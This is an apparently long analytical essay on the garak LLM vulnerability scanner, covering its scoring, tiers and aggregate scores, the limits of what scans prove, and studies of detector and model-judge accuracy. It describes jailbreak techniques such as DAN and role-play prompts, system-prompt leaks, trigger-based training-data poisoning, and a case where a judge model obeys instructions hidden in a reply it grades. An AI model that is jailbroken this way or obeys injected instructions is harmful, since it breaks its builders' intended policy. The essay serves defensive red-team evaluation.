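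A target can do well in this comparison and still be easy to attack. If the reference models pass a jailbreak probe only 15% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, a target that passes 30% of the time gets a Z-score of +1.5. That is much better than average, but the target still fails on 70% of replies. Conversely, a target that passes 96% of the time gets a Z-score of −3 if the average is 99% and the standard deviation is one point.

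When every reference model has the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The maintainers avoid this by setting a minimum standard deviation, which they also intend to reflect that the set is only a sample of all models. In these cases, the Z-score depends heavily on the minimum they chose. If all the reference models pass every time and the target passes 96% of the time, a minimum of two percentage points gives a Z-score of −2 and a minimum of four gives −1.

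Z-scores are easiest to read when pass rates follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of models between −1 and +1. Pass rates often won't follow one, because they can't go above 100% and good models cluster near the top. Suppose nine of ten reference models pass every time and the tenth never does. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 30 points, so a target that passes 60% of the time gets a Z-score of −1, the edge of the ordinary range, although nine of the ten models did far better. The maintainers use the Shapiro–Wilk test to check how closely the pass rates follow a bell curve. The test can flag a case like this, but it doesn't change the Z-score.

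### Grades

garak turns each pass rate and each Z-score into a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The maintainers call these DEFCON grades, after the American military's scale of alert, on which 1 is the most serious level.

For Z-scores, the worst 15% of models get a 1, about 30% get a 2, about 30% get a 4, and the best 15% get a 5. The middle 10%, with Z-scores between −0.125 and +0.125, count as average and are labelled "competitive". For pass rates, anything below 40% gets a 1 or a 2, so a target with a pass rate of 41% avoids the two lowest absolute grades even though it fails more often than it passes. The maintainers set the boundaries from their experience of many runs, so the grades involve a good deal of judgement.

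By default, the HTML summary gives each group of probes the lowest grade in that group, so a group with nine excellent results and one terrible one is graded terrible. Users can switch to a mean or a median, but the maintainers advise against both because they hide too much. This seems right for a security test, where the reader needs to find the weak point.

### Tiers

garak's maintainers also rank the probes themselves, since some failures matter more than others. There are four tiers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and 9.

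| Tier | When a bad result matters | Typical probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A low pass rate or a low Z-score may be a problem | Jailbreaks, terminal escape codes, code that exploits other software |
| 2 | A low Z-score may be a problem | Writing malware, repeating training data |
| 3 | It depends on the application | Encoded messages, unsafe model file formats |
| 9 | Usually safe to ignore | Duplicate, outdated or non-adversarial probes |

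A probe generally ranks higher if a failure points to a security risk, and also if the other conditions for an attack are common. The maintainers illustrate this with template injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run code by inserting it into the template for a web page. Testing whether a model will help with this is useful for Jinja, a popular template language, but would be almost useless to a company for a language that only ever ran on an obsolete type of computer. Probes of resistance to adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks, also get priority.

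How common a property is among models can also break ties. Nearly all modern models can read Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, so a model that couldn't would be an interesting result. A property is less useful to measure if nearly every model gets a middling result on it.

The maintainers also give a second set of definitions, centred on whole systems, that is much stricter about tier 1. Under those definitions, any pass rate below 100% on a tier 1 probe suggests a vulnerability that someone could exploit now or later. Under the definitions in the table, a low pass rate means one below 40%. The two sets can therefore lead to opposite reactions to the same result, although garak's documentation presents them as compatible because most probes land in the same tier either way. For example, a tier 1 probe with an 84% pass rate and an average Z-score would cause no concern under the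 table's definitions, but would be a reason to look for a flaw under the second set. The stricter reading is safer for a company that is about to connect its chatbot to email and payments.

### TBSA: one number for a whole run

Managers often want a single score, and garak can produce one called TBSA, which its documentation expands as both "Tier-Based Score Aggregation" and "Tier-Biased Score Aggregate". The score runs from 1.0 (worst) to 5.0 (best). The maintainers wanted a score that developers and security staff could easily understand and that would make failures in important probes visible.

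To start the calculation, garak takes the lower of the pass-rate grade and the Z-score grade for each pairing of probe and detector. The target that passed 30% of the time against an average of 15% would get a 5 for its Z-score but at most a 2 for its pass rate, so garak would use the pass-rate grade. It then sorts the results by tier and drops everything below tier 2.

Next, garak takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two remaining tiers. The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low grades lower it much more than they lower an ordinary average. It then combines the two means, giving tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2, and rounds the result to one decimal place.

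Suppose the company scans its chatbot with five probes, each with one detector. In tier 1, the chatbot gets a 5 for terminal escape codes, a 5 for template injection and a 1 for jailbreaks. In tier 2, it gets a 4 for malware and a 3 for repeating training data.

- Tier 1: 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.14
- Tier 2: 2 / (1/4 + 1/3) = 3.43
- TBSA: (2 × 2.14 + 3.43) / 3 = 2.57, which rounds to 2.6

With arithmetic means, the tiers would have scored 3.67 and 3.5, and the total would have been 3.6. That looks decent even though the chatbot fails badly on jailbreaks. The next table compares this example with some variations that have the same tier 2 grades.

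| Tier 1 grades | Total with arithmetic means | TBSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 5, 5 (no jailbreak probe) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first two chatbots have the same arithmetic mean, but their TBSA scores differ by almost a whole point because only the first has a serious weakness. The third row shows how sensitive the score is at the bottom of the scale. Moving one probe from grade 1 to grade 2 adds 0.8, and a few replies could change the grade if the pass rate is close to a boundary. None of the steps carries the confidence intervals forward, so the final score doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

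The last row is more troubling because the company raised its score from 2.6 to 4.5 by leaving out the probe its chatbot failed. A low grade also reduces the harmonic mean much less in a large scan. With nineteen grades of 5 and a single 1, the tier 1 mean is still 4.2. A chatbot could therefore have one severe, repeatable weakness and still get a TBSA that most people would be pleased with. The weakness would still show up in the HTML summary, where garak uses the minimum for each group.

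garak's maintainers write that relying on TBSA in place of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions", and tell users, "do not let other people do this". *analyze*, the reference page for garak's analysis tools, calls the score "lossy and difficult to make comparable". The maintainers suggest using it only when someone absolutely needs a single number.

Scores are comparable only between runs that use the same version of garak and the same configuration. The maintainers expect a target's TBSA to fall as garak's version number rises, even if the target hasn't changed. They don't give a reason, but new probes and stronger reference models would both have this effect. If the company upgrades garak and its chatbot drops from 3.9 to 3.4, it shouldn't conclude that the chatbot has got worse. To find out, it would need to scan the old and new chatbots with the same version of garak.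 The TBSA tool prints a checksum, a short code that helps users tell whether two runs are comparable. Runs with different codes aren't comparable.

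## What a scan result can prove in principle

Suppose the company scans its chatbot for jailbreaks, collects 1,000 replies and gets no hits. This shows only that the scan detected no jailbreaks in those replies, which is a much narrower claim than that the chatbot resists jailbreaks. A single hit would have settled more, because one successful jailbreak is enough to show that the chatbot can be jailbroken.

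### One hit and a thousand passes

If one reply contains the salary list, the chatbot can leak the salary list. Someone has to read the reply to confirm the leak, because the detector may be wrong. A confirmed leak still counts even if every later reply is safe. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Their criticisms of attack success rates mostly don't apply to it, because it doesn't depend on a rate.

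Passes can make a high failure rate unlikely, but they can't prove that the chatbot will never fail, since it may fail on the next prompt. If each reply independently has the same chance p of being a hit, the chance of no hits in 1,000 replies is (1 − p)^1000.

| True failure rate | Chance of no hits in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

If a scan of 1,000 replies produces no hits, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% or more would have produced at least one hit about 95% of the time. But with a failure rate of 0.1%, the same scan would produce no hits 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a scan with no hits is three divided by the number of replies. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies, and ruling out one in a million takes about three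 million.

In practice the limit is usually higher than 0.3%. If the 1,000 replies came from twenty probes, each testing for a different kind of failure, each kind got only fifty replies, and the limit for each is about 6%. Replies to the same prompt also tend to be similar. If the company sent 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt either always works or never does, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information and the limit is about 3%. A detector that misses one real failure in five raises the original 0.3% limit to nearly 0.4%.

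### Attackers choose their prompts

These limits apply only to prompts drawn the way the scan drew them. Contributors took many of garak's prompts from research papers and online communities and wrote others to fit a template, so the prompts are not a random sample of what people might type. Strictly, the 0.3% describes what would happen if the company sent more prompts from the same sources.

An attacker looks for a prompt that works rather than sampling at random. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to ask the chatbot for the salary list, and only one works, but it works every time. The average failure rate is 0.01%, and a scan that tries 1,000 of the prompts at random will miss the bad one 90% of the time. An attacker who finds it can get the list on every attempt, and so can anyone they share it with. The scan estimates the average failure rate across prompts, which puts no useful limit on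 how often the model fails on the worst one.

Attackers can also learn from each refusal and reword the next attempt. Derczynski and colleagues accept that a fixed list of prompts makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what someone could type. They therefore included a few adaptive probes, though most of garak's probes followed a set plan.

An attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that other researchers had written for a study of jailbreaks and sent them, with no jailbreak attached, to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. They sampled fifty replies to each request, using a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random and that users of a finished chatbot usually can't change. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success for the attacker. The original study had reported 31% for the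 same model with one reply per request. The two teams used different judges, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the increase probably came from asking again.

Derczynski and colleagues conclude that garak cannot give a comprehensive answer about a model's security. They write that vulnerabilities are an open class and that nobody can know the full set even for one model. They designed garak to support human assessment. They also note that automatic detection is hard because replies are as varied as text itself. Each new model produces new forms of output, so people may have to label a fresh set of replies for every model before they can say how accurate a detector is. garak also doesn't deal with security problems in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls.

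### No policy, no failure mode

Even a confirmed hit depends on somebody having decided that the reply is bad. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". In their view, getting a model with no policy to produce nasty text may be bad form, but it isn't a security issue. They draw on work by Eric Wallace and colleagues, who describe attacks as conflicts between what the application's builder wants, what the user wants, and the instructions in the output of outside tools. If the builder has no stated intentions, the attacker has nothing to override.

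Taken literally, this argument goes too far, because an employee whose salary leaks to a colleague has a legitimate complaint even if the company had no written rule against it. Derczynski and colleagues could reply that the policy was obvious, and for leaks and thefts it nearly always is. The argument is stronger for content, where reasonable companies disagree about what to allow.

The 160 requests from the jailbreak study show how much can go wrong without a clear policy. The study's researchers meant each one to break the usage policies of major AI companies. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly allowed answering two. The other seven were borderline.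 The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such activities. Many of those successes may have been answers the chatbot was allowed to give.

garak's maintainers have started to build this idea into the tool. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026) describes a type of scan that separates an attack's technique, meaning how the attacker delivers the request, from its intent. In the grandmother probes, for example, the technique is a nostalgic role-play and the intent might be to get hate speech or a software product key. An ordinary garak probe has a fixed intent. The new kind can apply one technique to many intents, and the report then shows which combinations worked.

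The first step is to check what the target does when someone asks plainly, without an attack. garak's maintainers call the result the observed policy. They record it in a tree of behaviours with four main branches: chat, tasks, meta and safety. For example, toxicity is a category in the safety branch, and hate speech is one of its subcategories. A policy marks each behaviour as allowed, not allowed or undecided, and a subcategory with no mark takes the mark of the category above it.

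Suppose garak asks the company's chatbot for a fraudulent email fifty times plainly, then fifty times inside a grandmother story. If the chatbot never complies with the plain request but complies twenty times with the story, the story is a jailbreak. If it complies 48 times with the plain request and 49 times with the story, the story makes no real difference, because the chatbot writes fraudulent emails for anyone who asks. A scan without the plain requests would give an attack success rate of 40% in the first case and 98% in the second. The second chatbot would look far easier to jailbreak, even though it complies almost as often without the story.

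If a model does something when asked plainly, garak's maintainers say that behaviour is part of the model's policy. A model with no safeguards would therefore have almost no jailbreaks, because its policy would already allow almost everything. The observed policy describes only what the model does, so the company still has to decide what it should do. garak lets users write that intended policy in the same format and list where the two differ. A company should look at those differences first.

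As of July 2026, the maintainers described Context-Aware Scanning as "experimental and incomplete". They did not yet have tests for every behaviour in the tree, and the tree leaves out many behaviours on purpose. If the user doesn't choose any intents, garak uses the whole safety branch, which may have little to do with a company's own rules. The company can get much of the benefit without this feature by sending each request plainly before trying any attack.

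### Scores as a benchmark

Derczynski and colleagues thought treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless". Users can and should configure each run differently, because their applications differ. A benchmark also suits people who already know which failures to measure and how to provoke them, and a red team doesn't know this in advance. Finally, they see little meaning in ranking outputs by harm, since how harmful an output is depends on the application.

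Their other argument is that benchmarks age. This affects any public set of prompts, and it gets worse if the prompts end up in training data from the web. Scores then rise, while a smaller share of the set still resembles real attacks. The garak team ran into this when they trained one of their adaptive probes on a public collection of hostile conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They noted that the data was already somewhat stale, because developers had used the same conversations to train models not to fail.

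The paper doesn't quite follow its own advice, because it includes what it calls benchmark results for this probe on seven models. Toxicity rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4's rate was 2.9%, worse than its predecessor's. A reader could easily take that gap for a finding about GPT-4, but it would amount to only one or two replies, since the team ran just ten or twenty conversations of five exchanges with each model (the paper gives both figures).

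garak's calibrated scores, which compare a target with a reference set of recent models, came later and are a partial answer to ageing. If nearly all the reference models pass an old jailbreak probe, a user can see that passing it is nothing special. That doesn't make the old prompts resemble current attacks again. Nor do the scores provide a steady yardstick, since they change from one version of garak to the next.

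Another response is to keep adding new prompts. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, has built a scanner on top of garak and takes some of its probes from a programme that pays researchers for new attacks. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free version has 179 community probes and six from that programme, while a commercial version has nearly 500 that 0DIN has not yet made public. Secret probes should stay useful for longer because developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check what they measure. Mozilla also offers companies a benchmark comparison with leading models, a use that the garak paper rejected.

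Chouldechova and colleagues take a more moderate position, which I think is harder to fault than the garak paper's blanket rejection.

They argue that attack success rates can be compared if the rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are accurate enough to estimate it. Their analogy is a medical trial, in which nobody would compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one.

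Researchers have made roughly that mistake with jailbreaks. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 13B, and 31% for an established rival. To test their own method, the team generated 392 replies to each request, across 49 configurations of the model, and counted the request as a success if the most promising reply was harmful. They generated only one reply per request for the rival method. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

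The second condition can fail even when both systems face identical tests. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of their replies and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good replies, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good replies. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

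By these standards, the company can reasonably compare last month's chatbot with this month's if it scans both in the same way and reads enough replies from each to check that the detector judges both chatbots alike. The result would still apply only to the prompts used. Comparing its score with a competitor's published score would be much riskier, because the competitor may have counted successes differently.

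### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

Nvidia calls garak a vulnerability scanner, but the company's red team argues that models rarely have vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue's sense. Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, uses the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, someone sends queries through a website to extract private data a little at a time. The database answers the queries as designed, and the flaw is in the website that let them through. By the same reasoning, a jailbroken model is only doing what its training makes it do, and the fault lies with the application that failed to limit the queries or filter the replies.

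Nvidia proposes deciding whether a model should get a CVE number by asking whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help users identify and fix it. Nvidia's answer to both questions is nearly always no. Attackers can jailbreak any model they can query without restriction, copy it, or extract its training data, so users would learn nothing new from a number. If a model file runs malicious code when someone opens it, the number should go to the software that loads the file.

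Nvidia makes one exception, for attacks that plant examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a secret trigger. In that case a particular file is compromised, and users can identify and replace it. Even so, Nvidia thinks checking where data and models come from will often be a better remedy.

Others make a similar distinction. According to the October minutes of the CVE Board (2025), an AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google left jailbreaks and prompt injections out of its reward programme for AI flaws but still encourages people to report them. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms.

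Nvidia's first question is less decisive than it looks, because a program that does exactly what its code makes it do still has a bug if that isn't what its developers intended. If developers trained a model to refuse requests for malware, refusing is part of its intended function, and a jailbreak makes it fail at that. Nvidia can still say that writing malware on request doesn't by itself breach anyone's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is a stronger reason to withhold a CVE number than the comparison with a database.

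The research organisation RAND argues for cataloguing flaws in models. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. Many arise from a model's data, design and training objectives, can persist from one version to the next, and are only partly fixable. Nvidia sees the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to keep such problems out of the CVE catalogue. Alhajjar and colleagues see them as structural risks that organisations have to manage through safeguards and monitoring, and want clear criteria for adding them to existing vulnerability-tracking systems. The two sides are closest on training data. RAND ranks it as the greatest overall risk, and it accounts for the one exception Nvidia makes.

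Some organisations already pay for reports of flaws in models. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* offers $500 for getting past a model's refusals, even if no data leaks, provided that the attack works on a stock model. 0DIN's *Program Scope* puts attacks that make an application read, write or execute something without permission in a separate category. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks, but its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for ones that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard system. These payments show that companies find such reports useful, but not that the reports belong in the CVE catalogue. A safeguard system around a model is also arguably part of the application in Nvidia's terms.

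The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has more than fifty records in its *Database* of garak probes run on the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, one for each probe. It files them as "measurements", a type of report that contains a quantitative result and the data behind it. AVID has paused additions to its separate list of vulnerabilities because, as garak co-author Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

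Many of AVID's other records describe jailbreaks that work on several models, which supports Nvidia's view that a number for each model would add little. But failure rates can differ between models, and a company choosing a model would want to know, for example, how often each one writes a dangerous image address. A measurement shows this without implying that there is a patch to install.

If Nvidia is right about where most vulnerabilities are, a scan of a bare model misses most of them. Access controls, which garak's developers say it doesn't deal with, are part of the application, and so is the code that handles the model's replies. A hit on the bare model shows what an application has to withstand, but a company has to attack its application to find out whether it does.

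## Tests of the scanner itself: detector accuracy and comparisons between tools

Suppose a jailbreak scan gives the company's chatbot an attack success rate of 5%. The chatbot may really fail on one reply in twenty, or it may never fail while a detector with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags one harmless reply in twenty. Nobody can tell which is true without knowing how often the detector is right.

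Detectors also miss successful attacks. garak's main detector for DAN jailbreaks looks for a label, "[DAN]", that jailbroken models often put before an answer. If 40 of 100 replies comply with the attacker but only 10 carry the label, garak reports an attack success rate of 10% instead of 40%. The company could bring the rate down to zero by telling the chatbot never to use square brackets, without making it any harder to jailbreak.

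### How garak's maintainers grade their detectors

From replies that people or language models have labelled, garak's maintainers calculate three figures for each detector they test:

- Precision is the share of the replies it flags that are real hits.
- Recall is the share of the real hits that it flags. (This is the same as sensitivity.)
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

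On a labelled set of 100 hits and 100 passes, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 80 of the hits and 5 of the passes. Its precision would be 80/85, or 94%, its recall 80%, and its F1 score 0.86.

The maintainers sort detectors into five bands by F1 score. A score above 0.8 is "excellent", above 0.6 "good", above 0.4 "moderate", above 0.2 "poor", and anything lower "critical".

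These bands are less informative than they look, because F1 depends on the share of real hits in the labelled set. In a scan of 1,000 replies with 67 real hits, the same detector's precision would fall to 53% and its F1 to 0.64, which would lower its rating from "excellent" to "good" even though it judges each reply the same way. A useless detector that flags every reply would also be rated "good" on the evenly split set, with a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

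The recall for hits and the recall for passes, which garak also records, are therefore better guides than F1 to how far a user can trust an attack success rate. The correction for detector mistakes also requires these two figures.

With at least 50 labelled replies, the maintainers can add a 95% confidence interval to the F1 score. They use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the hits and passes separately so that their proportions stay constant. If only five of 50 labelled replies were hits, an ordinary bootstrap would draw no hits in about one resample in 200, and recall could not be calculated for those resamples.

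The maintainers caution that F1 may mean little for detectors like the one that looks for "[DAN]", which do exactly what their code specifies. They treat a low score as a sign of where to extend the detector, not necessarily as a defect. That is a fair way to judge the code, but someone relying on the scan still misses any jailbreak the detector fails to catch.

garak keeps the results in a file called detector_metrics_summary.json. Its documentation shows the layout with sample values, which nobody should quote as measurements. The file is worth checking before a scan, since not every detector has an entry. For accuracy figures from outside the project, the main sources are two studies from Fujitsu.

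### Four scanners compared in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak with Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval, and Giskard, made by the company of the same name. They ran each tool against four models, using about 5,000 prompts in total: Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

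The researchers then labelled more than a thousand replies by hand, making sure that every type of attack was well represented. For each reply, they identified the attack's goal and decided whether the reply achieved it. They used the tools' mistakes on these replies to calculate a margin of error for each attack success rate. The averages in this table are unweighted means of the published margins across all targets and types of attack.

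| Tool | Main way of judging replies | Lowest and highest margin | Average margin | Average if the tiny margins are misprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | String matching | 0.05% to 26.4% | 12% | 15% |
| PyRIT | Model judge | 0.01% to 22.7% | 8% | 12% |
| Giskard | Model judge and string matching | 0.2% to 15.6% | 9% | 11% |
| CyberSecEval | Pattern matching | 10.7% to 19.8% | 16% | 16% |

The last column is there because some of the published margins are too small to be believable. PyRIT's test of longer conversations had 20 prompts, so a single wrong verdict would be an error of 5%, yet its margin for Command R is 0.1%. The published table probably mixes percentages with proportions, and 0.1 means 10%. If so, PyRIT is not the most reliable tool, although the researchers thought it was. The two tools that use model judges still do better than the other two, but by less.

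garak's largest margin came from a group of probes that try to draw out bias about race, sex or religion. garak gave Command R an attack success rate of 23% on these, with a margin of 26 points. According to Brokman and colleagues, this corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. A margin wider than the rate itself leaves open whether the attacks hardly ever worked or worked about half the time.

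In one of garak's mistakes, a prompt told the model to play a character called ANTI-DAN, and the detector searched for that name followed by a colon. The model introduced itself in character without the colon, so the detector recorded a pass. The researchers counted the reply as a successful attack. However, the model promised in character to be careful, so a reader could reasonably agree that the reply should pass, though not because the colon was missing. Giskard's string matching mistook the word "unethical" for part of a refusal, and so passed a reply in which the model offered to write unethical content.

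The choice of tool also affected which model looked safest. Command R was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak according to three tools, but the second hardest according to PyRIT. The success rates for jailbreaks on GPT-4o were 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Each tool used its own prompts and its own way of judging replies, so wrong verdicts explain only part of these gaps.

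Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for each type of attack. A scanner whose verdicts on malicious code fell below that minimum, for example, would not count as testing for malicious code, however many prompts it had. The rule is sensible, but a tool could pass it and still be a poor test, because accuracy on labelled replies doesn't account for attacks the tool never sent. Giskard had the smallest margin for jailbreaks on GPT-4o, 3%, but it tried only 90 jailbreak prompts, while garak tried 802.

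### garak's detectors against a model judge

Two of the Fujitsu researchers, Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein, studied garak again in 2026 with two colleagues. For *When Scanners Lie*, they ran 25 categories of garak probes on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They ran each scan three times, with the models' randomness set as low as possible. This produced 23,000 replies, although many of the repeats were probably near-copies.

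They scored every reply twice, first with garak's default detectors and then with Grok-4.1, a model from xAI that they asked whether the attack had succeeded. In 22 of the 25 categories, the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies. In six, they differed on more than half. The team then gave the replies in those 22 categories to a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which saw neither verdict. garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies and Grok agreed on 89%, averaged over the categories. Some of the individual results were much further apart:

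| Type of probe | garak's default detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims ("Misleading") | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Repetition that can make a model recite training data | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoded messages | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Completing text from the training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
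| Terminal escape codes | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Invented packages | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Questions with checkable answers ("Snowball") | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Test strings for antivirus and spam filters | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The 2% is too low to be ordinary inaccuracy, since reversing every verdict would have made the detector right 98% of the time. Either the detector and GPT-5.2 applied opposite criteria for failure, or someone read the scores backwards. The three weakest categories also account for much of the overall gap. Without them, garak's detectors average 81% and Grok 88%.

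These accuracy figures don't separate false alarms from misses, so they can't be used in the correction formula. In a category where 5% of replies are real hits, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate. A high figure may therefore partly mean that most of the replies were easy to classify.

The comparison also depends on GPT-5.2's labels being right. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If that rate holds for the whole set, Grok's accuracy against human labels is between 82% and 96%, depending on how often the two models make the same mistakes. For garak's detectors, the range is 65% to 79%. The ranges don't overlap, so Grok seems more accurate overall, provided that other people would label the replies as this researcher did.

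The same check gives less support to the figures for single categories. It covered about eight replies per category on average. Four of GPT-5.2's fourteen mistakes were in encoded messages, where it tended to count a partly decoded message as a success. The table's row for encoded messages therefore shows very little about either garak or Grok.

The researchers calculate that a reported attack success rate can be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the evaluator. They base this on a comparison of Grok with GPT-5.2, the two evaluators that agreed most often. The calculation assumes that all of an evaluator's mistakes push the rate in the same direction. In practice, false alarms and misses partly cancel out, so the error in the rate will usually be smaller, even though just as many individual verdicts would be wrong.

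Replacing all of the disputed detectors with Grok added $5.25 to the roughly $15 cost of a scan. Replacing only the few worst added 15 cents and raised average accuracy from 72% to 82%. Accuracy was highest, at 89.9%, when Grok replaced 17 of the 22. The team used the same replies to choose which detectors to replace and to measure the gain, so a new scan would probably gain a little less.

Fujitsu sells AI products, and its *llm vulnerability scanner and guardrails* advertises a scanner of its own that covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the two studies, though publishing the weak results for each category makes them easy to check.

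*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares its own method for finding a model's weaknesses with 11 of garak's 33 probe categories. It leaves out the jailbreak categories, which its method doesn't analyse. The paper compares what the two tools cover and doesn't test whether garak's verdicts are right.

It is unclear whether garak's detectors have improved since 2024, because the two Fujitsu studies used different targets, probes and measures of error. The first also relied on people's labels, whereas the second relied mostly on a model's. According to garak's release notes, the tool gained a model judge in 2024, but 82% of the built-in detectors in the version tested in 2026 (0.13.2) still used fixed rules. Neither study tested the trained refusal classifier, which arrived in 0.15.0 according to AppSec Santa. The fairest test would be to run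 old and new detectors on the same hand-labelled replies, which would take little work because the replies already exist.

### Where model judges go wrong

Garak's own detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did in four of the 22 categories, so Grok isn't a safe replacement for every detector. Three of the four are in the table: text from the training data, terminal escape codes, and test strings for antivirus and spam filters. In each, the detector looks for something specific. For example, when a model is asked to fill in a missing word in a passage from a novel, the detector can compare the reply with the correct word, whereas a judge model has to have memorized the novel.

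Invented packages show the same problem more clearly. *LLM as a Judge*, by Burton, Shala and Das, developers at the security company Trend Micro, describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 told a user to install a Python package called mlj. MLJ is a real machine learning framework, but for a different language, Julia. The developers asked GPT-4 whether the reply contained an invented package, and it missed the mistake. GPT-4 had learned about packages from the same kind of data as DeepSeek-R1, so it could be wrong in the same way.

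This casts doubt on one row of Fujitsu's table. On replies about packages, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 96% of the time, while garak's detector agreed with GPT-5.2 only 90% of the time. But GPT-5.2 judged from the probe's goal, the prompt and the reply, without a package index. When garak's detector looked up a name and GPT-5.2 disagreed, the detector may well have been right, unless its copy of the index was out of date.

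Burton and colleagues fixed the problem by having a language model pick the package names out of the reply and an ordinary program look them up in the public index. Like garak's package detector, this method still misses malicious packages.

A judge may also lack information that only the application's builder has. In another of their tests, a model leaked its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. GPT-4o, acting as judge, missed the leak because it had never seen the instructions, but detected it once the testers gave it a copy. For this kind of leak, a judge with a copy is better than string matching because it can recognise instructions that the model has reworded.

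Judges can also apply the wrong criteria. Brokman and colleagues found that PyRIT's judge passed a reply that began with a refusal but went on to give advice on hiding one's tracks online. Its explanation mentioned the advice but treated any refusal as enough to make the reply safe. Giskard's judge made the opposite mistake when a model properly refused to help hack a school's computers. It marked the refusal as a failure because the reply didn't offer a way to report problems, which a rule generated by Giskard required. The Fujitsu team's 2026 instructions for GPT-5.2 address the first mistake by specifying that a refusal phrase doesn't count if the reply still gives the information.

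A more worrying possibility is indirect prompt injection against the scanner itself, in which the judge follows instructions contained in the reply it is grading. Burton and colleagues sent a target an encoded message telling it to play a role and reveal its model family. The target decoded the message and repeated it without obeying. When the testers passed this reply to a judge built on a Llama model, the judge sometimes followed the instructions and revealed its own model family instead of giving a verdict.

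Their remedy is a filter that checks whether the judge's answer is a properly formed verdict. They put it after the judge because a filter in front would block the successful attacks that the judge is supposed to count. The filter would catch a judge that starts playing a character, but not one that the reply had manipulated into answering "pass" in the correct format.

Burton and colleagues also compared several models as judges on more than 800 human-labelled attacks and replies. Most were about equally accurate, although the small and cheap Mistral 7B came second to last. They recommend Trend Micro's own judge for its cost and accuracy, so that recommendation needs outside confirmation. They also trained a much smaller model on over 1,000 labelled replies and found it about as accurate as GPT-4, which suggests that examples of the specific task can make up for a model's small size.

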